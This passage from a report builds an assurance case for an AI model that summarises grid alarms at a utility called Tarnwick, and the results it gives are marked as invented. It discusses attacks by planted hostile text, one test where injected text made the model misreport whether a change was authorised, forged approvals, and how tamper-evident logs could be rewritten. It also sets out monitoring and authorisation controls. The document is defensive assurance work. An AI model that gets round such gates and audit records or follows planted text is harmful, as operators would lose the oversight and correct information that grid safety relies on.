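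The replies mostly concern who challenges the case and when. In Hawkins's method, the writers list the ways each level of the argument could be wrong and deal with them before starting the next. People who did not write the case then review it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the UK defence ministry rejected the risk-case approach. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable if they are short and the system's own operators help write them. At Tarnwick, shift staff should help with the first draft, and a security analyst should write two pages arguing that the summaries will cause somebody to miss a fault.

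Evidence also goes out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby weigh a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were true (*a*) and if the claim were false (*b*):

weight = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a model that resists planted text has a 90 percent chance of passing Tarnwick's hostile-text test, and one that does not has a 30 percent chance. The weight of a pass is the difference between these chances divided by their sum, which is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. After the developer updates the model, the old pass is evidence about a different version. If the old model had a 90 percent chance of passing if the new one resists planted text, and an 80 percent chance if it does not, the old pass has a weight of only about 0.06 as evidence about the new model. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to figures like these, but the comparison is useful even in words.

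The last criticism is false precision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated that a fragment of an AI case with seven parts would need 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent overall (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). Nobody can judge a language model's future behaviour that precisely. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such method gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods had usually offered a single example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment.

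Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that words can mislead too. Officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying the confidence in each part of an argument for general use, because the result is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. In their newer method, they consider whether sub-claims cover different problems or support each other, and they use it only after checking the logic and looking for objections. Tarnwick should give numbers for things it has counted, such as faults found in a drill, and leave out an overall confidence percentage.

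### A short case for the alarm summariser

Tarnwick's first case covers only the summaries of equipment alarms in the US control room. The engineers leave the ticket tool switched off at first, because opening a ticket is an action and would need its own sub-claim.

The claim is that, for the next 12 months, shift staff can safely use summaries written by the tested model version with the tested instructions, alongside the ordinary alarm list. "Safely" means that no one switches equipment because of a wrong, misleading or missing summary, that staff still find every fault on the alarm list within 15 minutes, and that protected data stays private. The results below are invented.

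| Sub-claim | Argument and evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff find faults that the model misses or misreports. | Staff work from the alarm list. In two drills they found all 12 injected faults in time. | With only 12 faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%. |
| 2. Planted text cannot hide a fault. | Software replaces outsiders' text with labels, and the alarm list does not pass through the model. In 60 hostile cases, every fault stayed visible on the list. | New software might let outsiders write in a field that nobody has checked. |
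| 3. The model cannot change anything. | Its account can only read exported data, and a one-way link protects the OT network. A tester using the account could not write anywhere. | Somebody could widen the permissions by mistake. |
| 4. The summaries do not expose protected data. | Software removes passwords and replaces device names with codes. No tracking token triggered during the trial. | A careful thief would leave the tokens alone. |
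| 5. Staff can work without the summaries. | Each control room worked without them for five days, and refusals appear on screen as warnings. | Nobody has tested an outage of 19 days. |
| 6. Sub-claims 1 to 5 cover every serious way the summariser could do harm. | Shift staff, protection engineers and an outside reviewer looked for others. | A review cannot prove that the list is complete. |

The case assumes that staff keep reading the alarm list, that nobody switches equipment because of a summary alone, and that the developer announces new versions. Each assumption needs someone responsible for it and a way to check it. To check the first, the control-room manager can compare when staff acknowledge an alarm with when the summary appears. If staff increasingly wait for the summary, the assumption is failing. Sub-claims 1, 2 and 5 would then fail together, which is another reason not to multiply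 six separate confidence figures.

The director responsible for the control room decides whether to accept the remaining doubts. British safety regulation uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing a risk when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Tarnwick might apply this principle to the doubt about a long outage. An on-site model would cost $300,000 and need a full-time engineer, and the director could reasonably decline to buy one if the five-day trials went well.

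### The same model with permission to change settings

Suppose that a year later Tarnwick wants the same model to change settings on office firewalls. The model version has not changed and the test results are recent, so a manager suggests adding a paragraph to the existing assurance case.

Sub-claim 3 is now false. Tarnwick would have to replace it with a claim that every change the model makes matches one an authorised person approved, and support that claim with tests of the authorisation gate.

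The damage to sub-claims 1 and 2 is easier to overlook. Both rely on the alarm list to limit the effect of a mistake, but the alarm list cannot stop a bad firewall setting and may not show one. The drills showed that people could find faults without the model, but that result would be just as likely whether the model's repairs were safe or dangerous, so it is not evidence for the new claim. The hostile-text tests also measured the wrong thing, because the testers tried to distort summaries rather than get a harmful repair approved.

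Sub-claim 4 fails if the model now reads configuration files, which may contain protected information that the old exports left out. Sub-claim 5 still holds for summaries, but a model that becomes unavailable halfway through a change could leave two firewalls with mismatched settings. The list of harms in sub-claim 6 omits this failure, as well as approvers who stop reading what they approve and separately approved changes that cause damage in combination.

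None of the six sub-claims carries over unchanged. The tests of how well the model reads alarms are still useful as background, but the new use needs its own case. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" for this purpose, which lists the permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, spending limits, rollback duties and audit records for each level of authority. They note that writing these duties down does not enforce them, so the engineers still have to build the controls.

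### What certificates and outside tests establish

Bidders will offer Tarnwick certificates, and some customers will ask Tarnwick for its own. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, requires a policy, named responsibilities, assessments of the risks and effects of the organisation's AI systems, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An outside body checks these arrangements, usually issues a certificate for three years and returns each year for a smaller audit. The certificate covers only the scope printed on it, which may not include the service Tarnwick buys.

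The standard contains no test with planted text and no pass mark for a model. If 80 percent of developers whose models resist manipulation held the certificate, and so did 80 percent of those whose models do not, the certificate would be no evidence for sub-claim 2. The certificate is better evidence for the assumption about new versions, because a certified developer should at least have someone responsible for telling customers about changes.

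A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. It always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so Tarnwick should ask for Type 2.

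The useful parts of the accountant's report come after the overall opinion. Suppose the accountant checked 25 employees who had left the developer and found two whose accounts still worked a week later. The opinion might still be favourable, but the US subsidiary has to remove access to protected grid information by the end of the day after someone leaves. The report also lists controls that the customer must operate, and it may exclude subcontractors such as the cloud provider. The report can support sub-claim 4, but it is not evidence that the summaries are correct.

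In an independent adversarial test, outsiders try to mislead or misuse the system. Any successful attack proves a weakness. If none succeeds, Tarnwick learns only that these testers found no weakness in that version with the time and access they had. A test of the developer's general model does not cover Tarnwick's instructions, log fields or permissions, so Tarnwick should commission a test of its own system. The testers should send their full report, including attacks that the engineers have since blocked, directly to the director who will sign the case.

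Haddon-Cave complains that audits of safety cases look at process and neglect substance. He quotes evidence given to an earlier rail inquiry that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. An auditor who accepted an ISO certificate as proof of sub-claim 2 would make the same mistake.

### Records an auditor can follow

An auditor will probably pick a past summary and ask what the model read, which version wrote it and what staff did next. Ordinary AI agent logs often lack this information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

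| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The name returned with each answer, any fallback model, the settings, and the date of the latest known safeguard change |
| Prompts | The full text sent, with the version number of Tarnwick's standing instructions |
| Retrieved data | Each log entry or document the model read, its source, and whether an outsider could have written it |
| Answers | The full text and the reason the model stopped |
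| Proposed and executed actions | The exact command in each case, the device, the time and the result |
| Approvals | The approver, the exact change approved, the time, and how often the system has used the approval |
| Refusals | Every refusal by the model, the authorisation gate or a person, with the reason |

Proposed and executed actions need separate records because the difference between them may be the fault the auditor is looking for. For the read-only summariser, the list of executed actions should be empty, and any attempt to use a tool should raise an alarm.

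Shah and Kathrotia planted faults, including forged sources and reused approvals, in half of 240 trial runs. Their full records revealed 98.3 percent of the faults, with no false alarms. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent. Records in a widely used tracing format revealed 23.3 percent and produced false alarms on 35 percent of the clean runs. Even without any checks by an AI model, the full records revealed 91.7 percent. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, so Tarnwick should not expect to catch 98 percent of its own failures.

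In Shah and Kathrotia's design, each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes later edits. However, an administrator who can rewrite the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint. The researchers exclude this attack, but an auditor has to consider it because the company under audit controls the store. Tarnwick can send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outside party, such as its audit firm. Anyone who rewrote last March's records would then also have to change the outside party's copy. The fingerprints cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded, so the engineers should also compare the records with the firewalls' own logs.

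Storage would cost little. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so 20,000 records a day from the summariser would take up less than 4 gigabytes a year. The full text would take more space. Tarnwick expects to send about 20 million tokens a day, which at roughly four bytes each comes to 80 megabytes a day, or about 88 gigabytes over three years. Three years is a sensible period for both subsidiaries because NERC's CIP standards generally require companies to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years. An office laptop could hold all of it. Screenshots would take up far more space, and Tarnwick should avoid sending the model images where text will do.

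Three years of prompts would be valuable to an intruder, so protecting the store costs more than filling it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and putting only fingerprints of it, made with a secret key, in the records that more people can see.

They recommend that existing systems first record actions and approvals, then label data sources, and later record the steps that shorten text. The summariser takes no actions, so Tarnwick should start by labelling the sources and recording the shortening steps, because that is where a summary is most likely to go wrong.

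### Events that reopen the case

Haddon-Cave found that safety cases were often ignored once signed. In Hawkins's method, the operator keeps looking for evidence against the safety case and reviews the case whenever the system or its use changes. During a review, the operator may have to restrict or stop the system. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the signs of a poor safety culture.

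Tarnwick can use the sub-claims to decide which tests to repeat.

| Event | Sub-claims in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | 1, 2, 5 | Replays, injected faults, hostile-text tests and the refusal audit |
| Classifier change | 5, and also 1 and 2 if another model now answers some requests | The refusal audit and the parts of the drill on refusals and substituted models. If the other model is untested, all the tests for a model update |
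| New tool | 2, 3, 6 | The permission test and hostile text aimed at the tool. If it can change anything, forged and altered approvals as well |
| New data source | 1, 2, 4 | The search for fields that outsiders can write in, hostile text in those fields, the check for protected data and a short replay |
| Relevant jailbreak report | 2 | The hostile-text tests, with the published technique added if the developer permits it |
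| Incident or near miss | Whichever it contradicts | A replay of the incident from the stored records, then similar cases that the engineers have not used before |
| Change in law | The scope of the claim and the records | A legal review, with model tests only if the law sets a new requirement for performance |
| Fewer staff or a new shift routine | 1, 2, 5 | The drill without the model |

Of the rows in the table, the model update takes the most work. Tarnwick assumed that testing a second developer's model would take 12 weeks of engineers' time. If testing each update took as long and the developer released four a year, the work would occupy one engineer for 48 weeks a year. Automating the tests will reduce this, but Tarnwick also needs a contract that lets it stay on a tested version and requires the developer to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing that version. Tarnwick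 can then skip some updates and test the others while the old version keeps running.

A smaller change requires less retesting. Suppose the weekly refusal audit shows nine refusals in 100 questions instead of the usual two, and the developer confirms that it has tightened a classifier. The same model still writes the summaries, so the engineers repeat the refusal tests but not the injected-fault tests. If some answers now come from a fallback model that Tarnwick has not tested, the engineers switch it off until they have tested it.

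An incident often reopens the assurance case twice, first because of the failure and then because of the fix. The engineers find the cause and reword the model's instructions to prevent a repeat, but the new wording may make the model less resistant to planted text. They therefore treat the rewording as a separate change and rerun the replays and hostile-text tests, using some test cases they have kept back.

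Some changes happen gradually, without any event listed in the table. Staff may stop reading the alarm list, or a substation's equipment may age until last year's faults are no longer typical. The claim therefore expires after 12 months even if none of the listed events has occurred.

### Criteria for approving, limiting or refusing

The director who signs the case has to understand it, including what happens in the control room when a summary is wrong, but need not know how a transformer model works internally. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that companies will use AI to produce well-written cases that nobody has thought through. They propose testing the decision-maker, for example by asking them to defend the case without AI help or by presenting a plausible automated argument that contains a mistake. The decision-maker would also list what they do not understand and say whether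 the decision depends on it. The researchers have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers, but an hour of such questions would take Tarnwick little effort.

Tarnwick sets its criteria before it sees the final results.

| Question | Approve | Approve with limits | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does current evidence cover the stated use? | All of it | Part of it, and software blocks the rest | The use is wider than the tests, and nothing enforces a narrower one |
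| Do staff find faults without the model? | All injected faults, each within 15 minutes | All of them, but only with extra staff, who are on the rota | They miss a fault or find it too late |
| Can planted text remove the only sign of a fault or attack? | Not in any test | Only in a task that Tarnwick has switched off | Yes, in a task that Tarnwick wants to keep |
| What stops an unapproved action? | The model has no way to act | A tested gate that allows only reversible changes to office IT | An instruction in the prompt |
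| Can an auditor reconstruct the model's work? | Yes, for 60 outputs chosen at random | Only minor details are missing, with a date for the repair | Nobody can tell which model answered or what it read |
| Does the director understand the case? | Yes | Yes, apart from listed points that do not affect the decision | The decision depends on something the director cannot explain |

One answer in the last column is enough to refuse approval, however good the other answers are. Approval without limits requires the first answer in every row. The answers should not be averaged, because excellent records would then make up for a model that hides attacks.

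By these criteria, the director approves the equipment-alarm summaries for 12 months. The director also approves the security-log summaries, but with limits, because those logs contain text from outsiders that an analyst may need to see. A rule-based detector must scan the original text first, its findings must appear above the summary, and analysts must not close an alert based on the summary alone. In testing, planted text caused the model to misreport whether a change had been authorised, so the engineers remove that task. This second approval lasts six months, and the head of security is responsible for the limits.

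The director refuses the request to let the model change office firewalls. The gate passed its tests, but nobody has measured whether Tarnwick's approvers notice a harmful proposal, so the evidence does not cover the stated use. Before the engineers ask again, the director requires the finished approval screen, six months of planted bad proposals with the results for each approver, and a successful rehearsal of reversing a change while the model is unavailable.
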